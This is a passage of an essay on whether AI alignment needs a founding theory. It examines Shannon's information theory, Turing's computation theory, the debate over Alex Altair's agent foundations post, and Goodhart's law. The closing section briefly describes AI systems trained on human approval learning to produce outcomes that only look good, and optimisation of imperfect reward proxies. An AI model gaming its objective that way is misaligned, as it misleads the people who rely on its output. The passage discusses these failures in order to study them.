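| Copies of each bit | Chance that the majority is wrong | Rate |
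|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1 |
| 3 | 3.4% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.2 |
| 25 | about 1 in 2 million | 0.04 |

Shannon proved that at any rate below 0.5, some code makes the chance of error on this channel as small as one likes, and that at any rate above 0.5 no code does. He acknowledged that one would instead expect perfect reliability to require a rate of zero. Sending a million bits with the reliability shown in the last row of the table takes 25 million uses of the channel with repetition, but only a little over 2 million with a good enough code.

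### The proof in outline

The method is to protect long blocks of bits together instead of each bit separately. With blocks of 10,000 bits and a rate of 0.4, each block carries 4,000 bits of message, so the sender needs 2^4,000 codewords, one for every possible message. Shannon's idea was to choose them at random. In effect, someone tosses a coin 10,000 times to write each codeword and gives the sender and the receiver the same list.

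In a block this long, noise flips very nearly 11% of the bits, or about 1,100. The receiver looks for a codeword that differs from the received block in about 1,100 places. The right codeword will almost certainly qualify, but a wrong one might too. Of the 2^10,000 possible blocks, about 2^5,000 differ from the received one in about 1,100 places, where the exponent 5,000 is the block length times the 0.5 bits of uncertainty per digit. A randomly chosen wrong codeword therefore has about a 2^−5,000 chance of being among them. There are 2^4,000 codewords, so the chance that any wrong one qualifies is at most about 2^4,000 × 2^−5,000 = 2^−1,000. Allowing for blocks with slightly more or fewer flips than average raises this figure, but it stays negligible. Longer blocks make it smaller, as long as the rate is below 0.5.

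This is an average over all the lists the coin might have produced. At least one list must do as well as the average, so a good code exists, even though the argument doesn't identify it.

The other half of the theorem, the converse, covers rates above capacity. At a rate of 0.6 there would be 2^6,000 codewords, and noise could turn each of them into any of about 2^5,000 blocks. The receiver can tell the codewords apart only if these groups of blocks hardly overlap. But without overlap they would take up about 2^11,000 blocks, and only 2^10,000 exist. Shannon gave a shorter argument. Capacity is defined as the largest possible value of H(X) − H(X|Y), so a source that feeds in 0.6 bits per use must leave the receiver with at least 0.1 bits of uncertainty per use. This limit applies to every code, including codes that nobody has thought of yet.

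Mathematicians were slow to recognize the theory's importance. Joseph Doob, reviewing Shannon's paper in 1949, wrote that "it is not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable". According to Pierce, mathematicians were not convinced before about 1950 that Shannon had done something important. He dates the first steps towards proofs that satisfied them to 1953, when Brockway McMillan and Aleksandr Khinchin published theirs. Shannon had degrees in both mathematics and electrical engineering, and he developed the theory among colleagues who were building communication systems.

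### The search for a usable code

Shannon admitted that following the method of his proof was "generally impractical". A receiver that compared each block with 2^4,000 codewords would never finish. He also pointed out that, except in some trivial or limiting cases, nobody had explicitly described a series of codes that approached the ideal. He suspected this was because it is hard to explicitly construct something that behaves as if it were random. But his argument implied that almost all codes of this kind are good, so the difficulty was to find one with enough structure for a machine to decode.

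His paper does contain one practical code, which his colleague Richard Hamming had devised. It sends four message bits in a block of seven. Number the positions 1 to 7 and put the message in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The sender sets the other three bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

- positions 4, 5, 6 and 7
- positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- positions 1, 3, 5 and 7

For the message 1011, the block is 0110011. If noise flips the sixth bit, the receiver gets 0110001. The receiver checks the groups in order, writing 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one, and gets 110. In binary, 110 is 6, the position of the error.

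The code corrects any single error in a block of seven bits. Shannon used it on an artificial channel that never makes more than one error per block, where its rate of 4/7 equals the capacity. On the channel with 11% errors, it would fail on more than one block in six, because that many blocks would contain two or more errors. The theory explains why no other code could be reliable at that rate on this channel, since 4/7 is about 0.57 and the capacity is 0.5.

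Costello and Forney (2006) report in *Channel Coding* that most researchers spent about the next two decades looking for codes with a neat algebraic structure, whose codewords differed from one another in as many places as possible. This work produced the Reed-Solomon codes of 1960, which later protected data from the Voyager spacecraft and on compact discs. It did not get researchers to the Shannon limit, which is what engineers call the capacity and the minimum signal power that follows from it. At a 1971 workshop in Florida, Ned Weldon compared coding theorists to rats that had spent too long in a small pen, in what people remember as the "coding is dead" talk.

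By then a much better answer had existed for about a decade. Robert Gallager had designed codes in his doctoral work in the early 1960s that used many parity checks like Hamming's, each involving only a few of the bits in a very long block. The decoder starts with a probability that each bit is a 1. It then uses each check to revise the estimate for each bit in that check, based on the estimates for the others, and repeats this until the estimates settle. This took too much computation for the electronics of the time, and coding theorists largely forgot the work for more than thirty years. Costello and Forney can explain the neglect in the 1960s and 1970s, but find it harder to explain why it lasted until the mid-1990s.

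The breakthrough came from outside the main line of research. Claude Berrou, a professor of circuit design, had been studying a decoder that he and his colleague Alain Glavieux hoped to build in silicon. He wondered whether feeding its output back in would improve the result. In 1993 Berrou, Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, which encode the same data twice with a simple code, scrambling the order of the bits in between. Two decoders then pass their estimates back and forth. Many in the audience assumed that the inventors had made a measurement error, but other laboratories confirmed the results within a year. Researchers soon rediscovered Gallager's codes and improved them. MIT News reported in 2010 that these codes had come closer to the limit than turbo codes and were part of wireless standards.

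Arıkan (2008) took a different route in *Channel polarization*, combining many copies of the same noisy channel into an equal number of artificial channels, almost all of which are either nearly perfect or nearly useless. The share of nearly perfect ones approaches the capacity of the original channel, at least for channels that work best when the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often. With the 11% channel, about half would become nearly perfect. The sender puts the message only through those. Arıkan proved that these polar codes reach capacity, with encoding and decoding work that grows only in proportion to N log N for blocks of length N. It had taken sixty years from Shannon's theory to find an explicit, efficient method with a proof.

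Throughout the search, engineers could measure how far their schemes were from Shannon's limit. The figures that follow, from Costello and Forney, are for a channel with the kind of random noise found in radio receivers. They compare each scheme with the limit for its own data rate, at error rates of about 1 in 100,000 (1 in a million for the last). Decibels are logarithmic, so the last column converts them into a ratio of signal power.

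| Scheme | Distance from the limit | Power, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No coding | 7.8 dB | 6 times |
| NASA's standard code, 1970s | 2.5 dB | 1.8 times |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 0.7 dB | 1.2 times |
| Improved Gallager code, in simulation | 0.04 dB | 1.01 times |

In 1971, anyone who compared existing codes with the limit could see that there was still plenty to gain, but not whether achieving it was practical, which was closer to Weldon's point. Integrated circuits later made it practical by becoming roughly a million times faster between 1971 and 2006. After turbo codes, the same comparison showed that very little remained to gain on this kind of channel.

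Shannon's random-coding argument did not explain how to build a good code, but it did suggest what kind of code to look for. Elias, Gallager and others looked for codes that resembled random ones because Shannon had shown that random ones work. Gérard Battail, who inspired Berrou and Glavieux, had long urged the same approach. TU Berlin's *Overview of Practical Channel Codes* therefore understates the proof's value when it describes the argument as giving no hint of how to build a good code. The researchers who spent two decades maximising the differences between codewords also knew Shannon's limit, but knowing it did not show them that they were optimising the wrong thing.

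### Did communication need the theory?

Communication became a large and dependable industry without needing Shannon's theory. Morse's code already gave the most common letter, E, the shortest signal, which is the principle behind the code for A, B, C and D. Pulse-code modulation, which turns speech into binary digits, also predates the theory, and a military system that used it was publicly demonstrated in 1945. Even error correction is not clearly a product of the theory, since Pierce points out that the mistakes of relay computers, not information theory, led Hamming to his codes.

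Before Shannon's theory, engineers did not know that they could have almost perfect reliability without giving up speed. Using more power or repetition would not have shown them this, because experience with both supported the belief that each improvement in reliability must take more power or time. Engineers also had no way to rule out impossible schemes. Pierce compares the theory to the laws of thermodynamics, which separate the possible from the impossible. He says that after 1948, ingenious people stopped inventing the equivalent of perpetual motion machines.

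Pierce's account also shows the theory's limits. He and his colleagues had expected to get particular answers by "turning a mathematical crank", but he recalls that this usually failed when a problem was real and serious. They got "perhaps wisdom rather than knowledge" instead. Colour television, for example, saves bandwidth by exploiting the weaknesses of the human eye. Pierce credits the theory with the way engineers think about such schemes, but he credits human ingenuity with the schemes themselves. Some early attempts to apply the theory, including efforts to squeeze signals into narrower bands, went in the wrong direction.

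In 1973 he thought error-correcting codes were most useful in rare special cases, such as transmissions from spacecraft. That part of his verdict is now out of date, because compact discs, mobile phones and computer networks have made the codes ordinary. Guizzo therefore dates the revolution to decades after the paper, when the hardware had caught up. The delay matters because people now hold up the theory as a model for work that has a deadline.

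The premise that some fields became reliable once they had a founding theory therefore needs rewording for communication, which was reliable enough to sell before 1948. The theory showed that much greater reliability was possible for a fixed reduction in speed, and engineers then took about 45 years to come close to it. The history also can't show what happens to a field that has no theory and must succeed at the first attempt, because telegraph companies could resend a garbled telegram.

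The theory also had a subject that was unusually easy to model. Costello and Forney explain that engineers first used the most powerful codes in deep-space communication, partly because the only noise there arises in the receiver and matches the mathematical model. This noise doesn't change when engineers adopt a better code, but an AI system under training may change in response to whatever its developers measure, so a mathematical model could fit it much less well.

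### A yardstick for founding theories

Shannon's achievement has four parts, and they make a useful test for any theory that people compare with his.

1. **A defined quantity.** Anyone who knows a channel's error probabilities can calculate its capacity, and two people who do so will get the same number.
2. **A proof of what is achievable.** At every rate below capacity, some code makes errors as rare as one likes.
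3. **A proof of what is not achievable.** At rates above capacity, no code does, however ingenious its inventor.
4. **A target for practice.** Engineers can measure how far a real system falls short of the limit, and can tell whether a new one is closer.

The target is so precise because the two proofs arrive at the same number. But Pierce says that in many problems a gap remained between what engineers could prove possible and what they could prove impossible, though even then the theory gave them a general idea of where the limits lay.

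Shannon did not supply a usable method, so a theory of agency could fully match his achievement and still leave developers waiting decades for something to build.

### "The Bandwagon"

Within a few years Shannon was famous, and people in other fields wanted to use his theory. Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman describe this enthusiasm in *TMI*, a chapter of their Shannon biography *A Mind at Play*. In December 1953 *Fortune* magazine introduced information theory alongside relativity and quantum theory. Shannon had seen a draft and asked for a more modest opening, but the magazine didn't tone it down. One researcher proposed using the theory to analyse birdsong, because birds also have to communicate through noise. In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the radio engineers' professional group on information theory, asked whether its members should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology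 and linguistics.

Shannon replied in 1956 with "The Bandwagon", a note of fewer than 600 words. He said the theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments" and was no panacea even for communication engineers. Its core was a branch of mathematics, and its results were aimed in a specific direction that might be irrelevant to psychology or economics. He added that using a few exciting words such as "information" and "entropy" would not solve everyone's problems. He believed many of the concepts would prove useful in other fields, but said that establishing this was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain".

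Pierce gives an example of information theory being misapplied. In the early 1950s Homer Jacobson estimated the information capacity of the human ear at about 50,000 bits per second. Pierce thought the figure unreasonably high, but his deeper objection was that Shannon's theorem, which gives capacity its importance, doesn't apply to the ear. The theorem assumes that engineers can choose a code to suit a known source and a known channel. In the ear, the code is already fixed, and nobody knows the details of the source or of what the brain does with the result.

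Shannon's warning about borrowing applies to researchers who use entropy or mutual information to describe agents, but not to those who cite his theory only to show what a theory can do for a field. The first group has to show again, for agents, that these quantities govern anything. Shannon said that such work in a new field would take "the slow tedious process of hypothesis and experimental verification". Agent foundations researchers can prove theorems now, but according to Altair, they don't yet have the agents to test them on.

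## Turing's theory and the record of theory made in advance

### The decision problem

Alan Turing's theory of computation is the best-known case of a founding theory that came before its technology. Turing published it in 1936, five years before the first working programmable, general-purpose computer. He was trying to answer a question from a logic textbook by David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann, not to build a computer. The question, known as the decision problem or Entscheidungsproblem, was whether a mechanical method could determine, for any formula of first-order logic, whether the formula has a proof. Mathematicians can state most of their axioms and theorems in first-order logic, so such a method could tell them whether a statement follows from given axioms before anyone had found a proof.

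Producing such a method is enough to prove that one exists, but a proof that none exists has to rule out every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of, and so needs an exact definition of a method. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, arrived at a definition by thinking about a person who calculates with pencil and paper, whom the paper calls a "computer".

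Turing's machine has a tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. It scans one square at a time and is always in one of a fixed, finite number of states. The state and the scanned symbol together determine what it does next. It can print or erase a symbol, move one square to the left or right, and change its state. Turing's first example starts in state 1 on a blank tape:

| State | What the machine does | Next state |
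|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prints 0 and moves right | 2 |
| 2 | Moves right | 3 |
| 3 | Prints 1 and moves right | 4 |
| 4 | Moves right | 1 |

It prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, using every other square. More complicated machines use the squares in between for rough notes.

Turing then had to argue that such machines can do everything a person computing by hand can. People can take in only a few symbols at a glance. For example, nobody sees immediately whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. If there were infinitely many symbols or states of mind, some would be too alike to tell apart. Writing more notes can replace a more complicated state of mind. A person's work therefore breaks down into small steps that a machine can copy.

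Turing admitted that arguments of this kind are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". He supported them by showing that his machines can compute many familiar numbers, including π and e. He also had an independent check, because Alonzo Church had recently reached the same conclusion about the decision problem from a very different definition. Turing outlined a proof that the two definitions are equivalent. Researchers looking for a definition of agency would face the same difficulty, since no one can prove mathematically that a definition captures what people mean by a word.

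### The universal machine and the halting argument

Turing wrote each machine's table of instructions as a single whole number. In his code, the first instruction in the table above is 3133253117. The 31 stands for state 1, the next 3 for a blank square, 32 for the symbol 0, 5 for a move to the right, 311 for state 2, and 7 for the end of the instruction. The number for the whole machine is 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317.

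A machine can therefore read a description of another machine from its own tape. Turing designed a universal machine that can imitate any other machine this way. It keeps a record of the other machine's tape and state, looks up the matching instruction in the description, carries it out on the record, and repeats. Changing what is on the universal machine's tape can make it do a different job without any change to the machine itself.

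The same idea leads to the theory's most famous limit, that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. The usual proof has four steps.

1. Suppose that someone has written a checker that always gives the right answer.
2. Use it to write a new program, Q. When Q receives the text of a program P, it runs the checker to find out whether P would stop if given its own text as input.
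3. If the answer is yes, Q goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, Q stops at once.
4. Now give Q its own text. If the checker's answer is that Q will stop, Q loops forever. If the answer is that Q won't stop, Q stops. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out that this argument isn't in Turing's paper. The word "halt" does not appear there, and his machines are meant to run forever. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

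Turing asked instead whether a machine will keep printing digits forever. Suppose a test for this exists. Someone could then build a machine, H, that goes through the whole numbers and tests whether each one describes a machine that never stops printing digits. H prints the first digit of the first such machine's output, the second digit of the second machine's output, and so on. H should always be able to finish its current step, so it never stops printing and must pass the test. But eventually H reaches its own number. To print its next digit, it has to work out that same digit of its own output, so it starts its whole calculation again and gets stuck at the same place. H prints nothing more, so the test was wrong about it.

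From this result Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a machine will ever print a 0. Hamkins and Nenu consider this question almost identical to the halting problem. Turing then showed how to write, for any machine, a formula of logic that has a proof if and only if the machine ever prints a 0. A method for deciding which formulas have proofs would therefore decide which machines print a 0. Since no method can do that, the decision problem has no solution.

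This limit applies only to methods that must work for every program. People can prove that a particular program will stop, and programmers can write programs so that the proof is easy.

Turing's definition also had to be corrected. He called a number computable if a machine can print its digits, but Hamkins and Nenu explain that no general program can add two numbers given this way. Suppose a program is adding 0.222… and 0.777…, and has read only 2s and 7s so far. Later digits could still put the sum above 1, if a pair adds up to ten or more, or below 1, if a pair adds up to eight or less. The program therefore can't safely print even the first digit, however long it waits. Turing recognised the problem in a correction published in 1938. The modern definition requires a series of approximations with a known maximum error. It counts the same numbers as computable, but lets programs do arithmetic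 with them.

Turing's theory has three of the four parts of Shannon's achievement: an exact definition, a proof of what is possible and a proof of what isn't. It lacks the fourth, a target for practical work. A calculation that takes a billion years still counts as computable, so computer builders could not use the theory to measure how good their machines were.

### What the first computers owed to the theory

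People could build computers without Turing's theory. Konrad Zuse, who studied civil engineering in Berlin and disliked its "big and awful calculations", began building a calculating machine in 1936. It never worked properly, but *The Stored-Program Universal Computer* (Copeland and Sommaruga, 2015) credits his later Z3, which was running in 1941, as the first working general-purpose digital computer controlled by a program. In Britain, Thomas Flowers designed Colossus, the first large electronic digital computer, which began breaking codes in February 1944. In the United States, groups at Harvard, Bell Labs and the University of Pennsylvania started building computers without knowing about Turing's paper.

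Historians disagree about the next step, the stored program. The Z3 read its instructions from punched film, and Howard Aiken's machine at Harvard read them from paper tape. To repeat a block of instructions, Aiken's operators had to punch it several times or glue the ends of the tape together to make a loop. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in memory and can go back to any of them. Turing's universal machine is similar, because it keeps the description it follows on the same tape as its work.

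Copeland and Sommaruga trace the stored-program concept to Turing's 1936 paper, and say that Turing and John von Neumann both developed it much further in 1945. They think most accounts exaggerate von Neumann's part. HuffPost's *What Apple and Microsoft Owe to Turing* (2013) goes further and credits Turing with inventing the stored program, a claim the computer scientist Moshe Vardi had dismissed earlier that year as "simply ahistorical".

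In *Actually, Turing Didn't Invent the Computer*, Haigh (2013) cites historical research showing that few people in the 1940s understood what Turing's work had to do with real computers. Haigh (2014) says it is simply wrong that Turing invented the computer. The best evidence comes from von Neumann, whose 1945 report on the EDVAC was the most influential early design for a stored-program computer. In a lecture that year, he explained the universal machine clearly and called the idea "simple and neat". He also said that the comparison with real computers fails because nobody can wait forever for an answer. But his design documents from 1945 and 1946 don't mention any feature of Turing's machine. The EDVAC report cites only one paper, on networks of idealised nerve cells, though that paper cites Turing.

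The historian who blogs as egdaylight, replying to Haigh and his co-author Mark Priestley, objects that a yes-or-no answer is too simple, because not everything von Neumann knew could be put into writing. The objection is fair, since a mathematician who has absorbed an idea may use it without citing it. Von Neumann's silence therefore doesn't prove that Turing had no influence on him, but it does make it hard to argue that the design depended on Turing's theory.

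The theory became important in the late 1950s and 1960s, when academics who wanted to make computer science a discipline adopted it as one of the field's foundations. With it, they could identify problems that no program can solve. The reliability of the early machines depended on relays, vacuum tubes and wiring, not on the theory.

### Comparing the dates

MIRI claims that humanity can lay theoretical foundations decades in advance when it tries. It bases this on three examples that Nate Soares gave in 2015: Turing and Church on computation, Kolmogorov on probability, and Shannon on chess.

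Turing's theory came about two decades before computer science became a discipline but only five years before the Z3, so whether it was decades ahead depends on which of the two it is compared with. It is also a poor example of deliberate preparation for a technology, because Turing was working on a problem about proofs.

Kolmogorov published his axioms of probability in 1933. They require every event to have a probability of at least zero, and the certain event to have a probability of one. If events exclude one another, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities, even for an infinite sequence of events.

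A puzzle that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889 shows why mathematicians wanted axioms for probability. The problem is to find the chance that a straight line drawn at random across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. The answer is 1/3 if you choose the two ends of the line at random, 1/2 if you choose a random direction and then a random distance from the centre, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. Under Kolmogorov's axioms there is no paradox, because "at random" has no meaning until someone has assigned the probabilities, and these three methods assign them differently.

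But Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat had worked out gambling odds in 1654, and insurers and astronomers had relied on probability for generations before Kolmogorov. His axioms put in order a practice that was already more than 250 years old. They did come about half a century before AI researchers began to build programs around probability in the 1980s, the use Soares had in mind, but Kolmogorov wasn't preparing for such programs.

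Shannon's 1950 chess paper fits the claim better. He wrote it to help people program computers to play chess, several years before any program could play a full game. But the paper describes a method for one board game with exact rules, and computers already existed.

Most founding theories came after one practice and before another:

| Theory | Practice that came before it | Practice that came after it |
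|---|---|---|
| Newton's mechanics, 1687 | Gunnery and astronomical tables | Spaceflight, from 1957 |
| Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, 1824 | Steam engines, from about 1700 | Diesel engines, 1890s |
| Maxwell's electromagnetism, 1865 | The electric telegraph, from the 1830s | Radio, 1890s |
| Kolmogorov's probability, 1933 | Gambling odds and insurance, from the 1600s | AI programs that handle uncertainty, 1980s |
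| Turing's computation, 1936 | Human computers and mechanical calculators | General-purpose computers, from 1941 |
| Shannon's information theory, 1948 | Telegraph, telephone and radio | Codes close to the limit, from 1993 |
| Quantum computing, 1980s | None | Small quantum computers, from the late 1990s |

People can cite the last column to show that theory comes first, or the middle one to show that practice does. For alignment, the disagreement is partly about which column today's AI belongs in. Someone who thinks current systems are already the relevant kind of agent will say that the practice has begun, but Alex Altair thinks the relevant agents do not exist yet.

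### Steam engines and alchemy

Steam engines are the standard example of practice coming before theory. Thomas Savery patented one in 1698, Thomas Newcomen built a better one in 1712, and James Watt made them far more efficient with a separate condenser in the 1760s. Carnot published his theory only in 1824, when the industry was more than a century old, and the theory of communication came similarly late. In its later form, Carnot's theory says that an engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of its heat into work, where T₁ is the temperature of the heat source and T₂ that of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, the limit is about 21%, whatever the design.

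Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, used this history in a well-known dispute with Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher. In December 2017 Rahimi accepted an award at NIPS, the main conference on neural networks, for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. In his talk he said that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists had made real discoveries in metallurgy, dyeing and glassmaking, but they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. One of his examples from machine learning was batch normalisation, a trick that makes neural networks train faster, which almost everyone used but nobody could properly explain. Rahimi thought alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing services, but he wanted systems used in health care and public debate to rest on rigorous knowledge.

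LeCun replied on Facebook that Rahimi was wrong and that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them. He listed the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio and data communication before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He also warned that demanding theory first can do harm, because the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years despite good evidence that they worked.

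LeCun's last two examples are Shannon and Turing. He is right that communication technology came before information theory and that computers came before computer science as a discipline, though Turing's paper came before both. The history mostly supports his view that useful machines don't need a theory first. But Rahimi had asked for enough understanding to trust a machine when people's health depends on it, and steam engines don't show that this can wait. Their boilers exploded and killed people for generations while engineers learned to build them safely. If alignment can't rely on trial and error, we may not be able to learn to build AI safely in the same way.

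### The debate over experiments

In August 2025 Altair's post *Agent foundations* started an argument about whether a field can prepare for a technology without doing experiments. Altair compares his work with computer science, and being asked about experiments feels to him like being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He thinks Archimedes could not have worked out the theory of computation, because nothing in his life would have suggested the idea of a computing machine, but that people who have had the relevant experience don't need much more data. He contrasts this with chemistry, where everyday observation leaves open far too many possible theories of matter. He believes people already know enough about agents and only need to understand what they know.

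Altair also wrote that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers, not doing pure mathematics for its own sake. Two commenters, gjm and dsj, doubted this. As dsj remembered Andrew Hodges's biography, Turing designed his theory as a tool for solving Hilbert's problem, and others only later found it convenient. Altair replied that he wasn't very confident of his claim. Turing's paper supports the commenters, since it presents the machines as a way to define computable numbers and then applies them to the decision problem. This helps Altair's case by showing that a theory can turn out to fit machines its author never planned, but it also removes the main example of someone deliberately doing what agent foundations researchers are trying to do.

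The longest reply to *Agent foundations* came from an anonymous commenter who does not work on AI safety. The commenter argued that people hear about pure mathematics that later became useful because those stories are interesting, but that the great majority of it never becomes useful. A researcher who starts from the famous cases will therefore overestimate how often elegance leads to truth. For every simple model that captures something real, there are a vast number of similar-looking models that don't, and distinguishing them requires data. The commenter also thought that Altair already had agents to study, namely people and current AI models, and questioned why a theory of agency that explains nothing about either would apply to the first dangerous AI. The commenter added that computation may have been unusually easy to formalise.

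Another commenter, aysja, replied that many basic scientific concepts came from thinking, citing Einstein's thought experiments on relativity, Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity, information theory, Turing machines, and Rolf Landauer's limit, which is the least heat a computer must give off when it erases a bit. aysja added that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a method that rarely succeeds may still be worth using if its successes are valuable enough. The critic answered that experiments are supposed to eliminate ideas, and that the theories aysja listed survived because scientists tested them against data.

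These examples support a position between the two. Einstein reached special relativity by reasoning about Maxwell's equations, which summed up decades of experiments. General relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859. Landauer derived his limit from thermodynamics and published it in 1961, but physicists didn't confirm it in the laboratory until 2012. Shannon worked among engineers with a century of practice behind them. In each case, one person's thinking was enough for the next step because other people had already gathered the facts. Altair claims something close to this about agents, so the disagreement is about whether people have already gathered the facts about agency.

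Altair's own examples from physics also relied on observation. He notes that cosmologists built a precise theory of the early universe without being able to intervene in it, and that nuclear physicists got the first reactions and detonations mostly right at the first attempt. But the cosmologists had telescopes, and the nuclear physicists had spent years measuring how neutrons behave.

Altair also explained in the comments that he had used "experiments" more narrowly than the critic assumed, to mean such things as training neural networks. He agreed that his theory would have to be checked against reality, and said he worried constantly about whether his assumptions matched the world. Once he had a theory that made strong claims, he would look for concrete ways to apply it, but he did not have one yet. He had been working on it for a little over three years and would not be surprised if it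 took several more.

Nate Showell, another commenter, objected that agent foundations makes no testable predictions about current or near-future systems. He compared it to string theory, which physicists can't test because it concerns energies far beyond their reach. Altair answered that he is trying to develop a theory that can make such predictions, and Showell asked to see any that Altair already had. Altair's answer seems to conflict with his post, where he says that experiments on existing AI models would be useless to him because the models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand. If the finished theory will make predictions about current systems, some facts about those systems should be relevant now, if only to rule out candidate theories.

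Cole Wyeth, for example, had predicted that large language models would do fairly well at approximating Solomonoff induction from examples in their input, without further training, and reported that they apparently do. Wyeth called the connection very loose, but the example shows that an idealised theory can suggest something to check on a real model.

In June 2026, Fernand0's *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations* argued against a compromise that many people in this debate would accept, that agent foundations is worthwhile but needs more empirical grounding. Fernand0 argues that only two positions are stable. One is that agency has a theory like the theory of computation, a self-contained set of concepts and proofs. Experiments would then have no place in it, just as building a computer adds nothing to the theory of computation. The other is that no such theory exists, in which case researchers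 should drop the idea and do empirical work on whatever real questions remain.

Turing's correction fits this account, since he didn't need a computer to discover that his definition made addition impossible. But Fernand0 accepts that data could help people decide which parts of the theory are worth pursuing, and insists only that this work happens outside the field. People who ask for empirical grounding are mostly asking for that work and don't much care which field it belongs to. Nobody yet knows which of Fernand0's two positions is true, and evidence about real agents is one of the few things that could help a researcher decide whether to work on the theory for another five years.

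### Von Neumann and the basis of heredity

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, relays an example from David Bau, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. In the 1940s and 1950s many people, including von Neumann, tried to work out the basic mechanisms of life from first principles. Von Neumann started from Turing's universal machine and designed a "universal constructor", a pattern in a simulated grid that reads a description of a machine and builds it. To reproduce, the constructor uses a description of itself twice, first as instructions and then as something to copy for its offspring. Von Neumann also reasoned that hereditary information must be digital, so that errors could be corrected, but he got no further. James Watson and Francis Crick found the structure of DNA in 1953 with the help of Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images, and according to Bau, almost all later progress in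 biochemistry came from the laboratory.

A reply to Kwa points out that this leaves out Erwin Schrödinger. In a 1944 book, he argued that the hereditary material must be an "aperiodic crystal". It had to be as stable as a crystal to last for generations, but it couldn't repeat like one, because a repeating pattern carries almost no information. Watson and Crick both said the book had influenced them. So von Neumann and Schrödinger each got something important right about heredity before anyone knew which molecule carried it. Neither could have worked out by reasoning that the molecule was DNA, or what its structure was.

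Theorists then tried to deduce the genetic code. DNA has four chemical letters, proteins have 20 kinds of building block, and three letters at a time give 64 combinations. In 1957 Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel proposed a simple, elegant but incorrect explanation of why only 20 of the 64 might have a meaning. They assumed that a cell must be able to read a long string of letters in only one way, wherever it starts. If AAA had a meaning, a cell could start in the wrong place in AAAAAA and still read AAA, so they ruled out the four combinations that repeat a single letter, which left 60. If ABC has a meaning, then BCA and CAB can't, because both appear inside ABCABC. Only one in each such group of three can have a meaning, which gives 20, exactly the number of building blocks. But in 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei found that a string made of a single repeated letter does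 produce a protein, and later experiments showed that nearly all of the 64 combinations stand for a building block.

### Allowing for selection

The anonymous critic says people forget cases like the theory of Crick, Griffith and Orgel. Suppose historians can name ten mathematical theories that came early and proved useful. The success rate is one in two if people attempted 20 such theories, but one in 200 if they attempted 2,000. The list of successes alone can't show which rate is closer to the truth, and neither Soares nor anyone in the debate over Altair's post counts the failures.

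A single famous success can still show that something is possible. Turing's paper shows that a mathematician can define a concept exactly, and prove permanent limits on it, before the machines exist. Aysja's point about value also holds, since a small chance of a theory as useful as Turing's may justify paying some people to look for it. But that argument works best when there is plenty of time. Someone who needs the theory within ten years has to know how often such theories are finished by a deadline, and the famous cases don't show this because hardly any of them had one.

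Quantum computing is the best precedent for deliberate preparation, and Altair mentions it. In the 1980s and 1990s, physicists and computer scientists worked out what a quantum computer could do when nobody had a useful one. They also proved that a reliable quantum computer could be built from unreliable parts, provided each part fails rarely enough. This is very close to what alignment researchers want. But the theorists started from quantum mechanics, an exact theory that physicists had tested for about 60 years, so they could define a quantum computer precisely before they proved anything about it.

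Altair thinks AI researchers are in a similar position because they already know the underlying laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and only have to work out what will happen. This is true of neural networks, whose every operation is known, but not yet of agents, because he and his colleagues are still looking for the right mathematical objects to describe them.

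## Definitions that hold under optimisation

John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?*, the version of the argument that relies most directly on information theory, suggests a way to recognise the right mathematical objects. He wants "True Names", mathematical definitions that still capture their concepts when someone optimises hard. He takes mutual information as the model for the definitions of goals, optimisation and world models that he thinks alignment needs.

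### Why approval is a poor target

An AI trained on people's labels of good and bad outcomes may learn to produce outcomes that only look good. Wentworth sees a second problem, which would remain even if every label were correct. Training selects a system that behaves well in the training environment, but the goal it has learned may lead it to behave differently in a new one. For example, evolution selected people for having descendants, but in the modern environment many people use condoms to avoid having children.

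Neither problem is severe until someone applies optimisation pressure and Goodhart's law takes effect. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law in 1975 while discussing monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Wentworth illustrates the law with a story about a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight.

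AI developers routinely use such stand-ins. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that having people check each response for helpfulness or accuracy is expensive, so the company trains a second model to predict people's preferences and uses its predictions as the objective. The article warns against optimising that objective too much. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies the same effect, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in past some critical point lowers performance on the true objective.

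### The radio example

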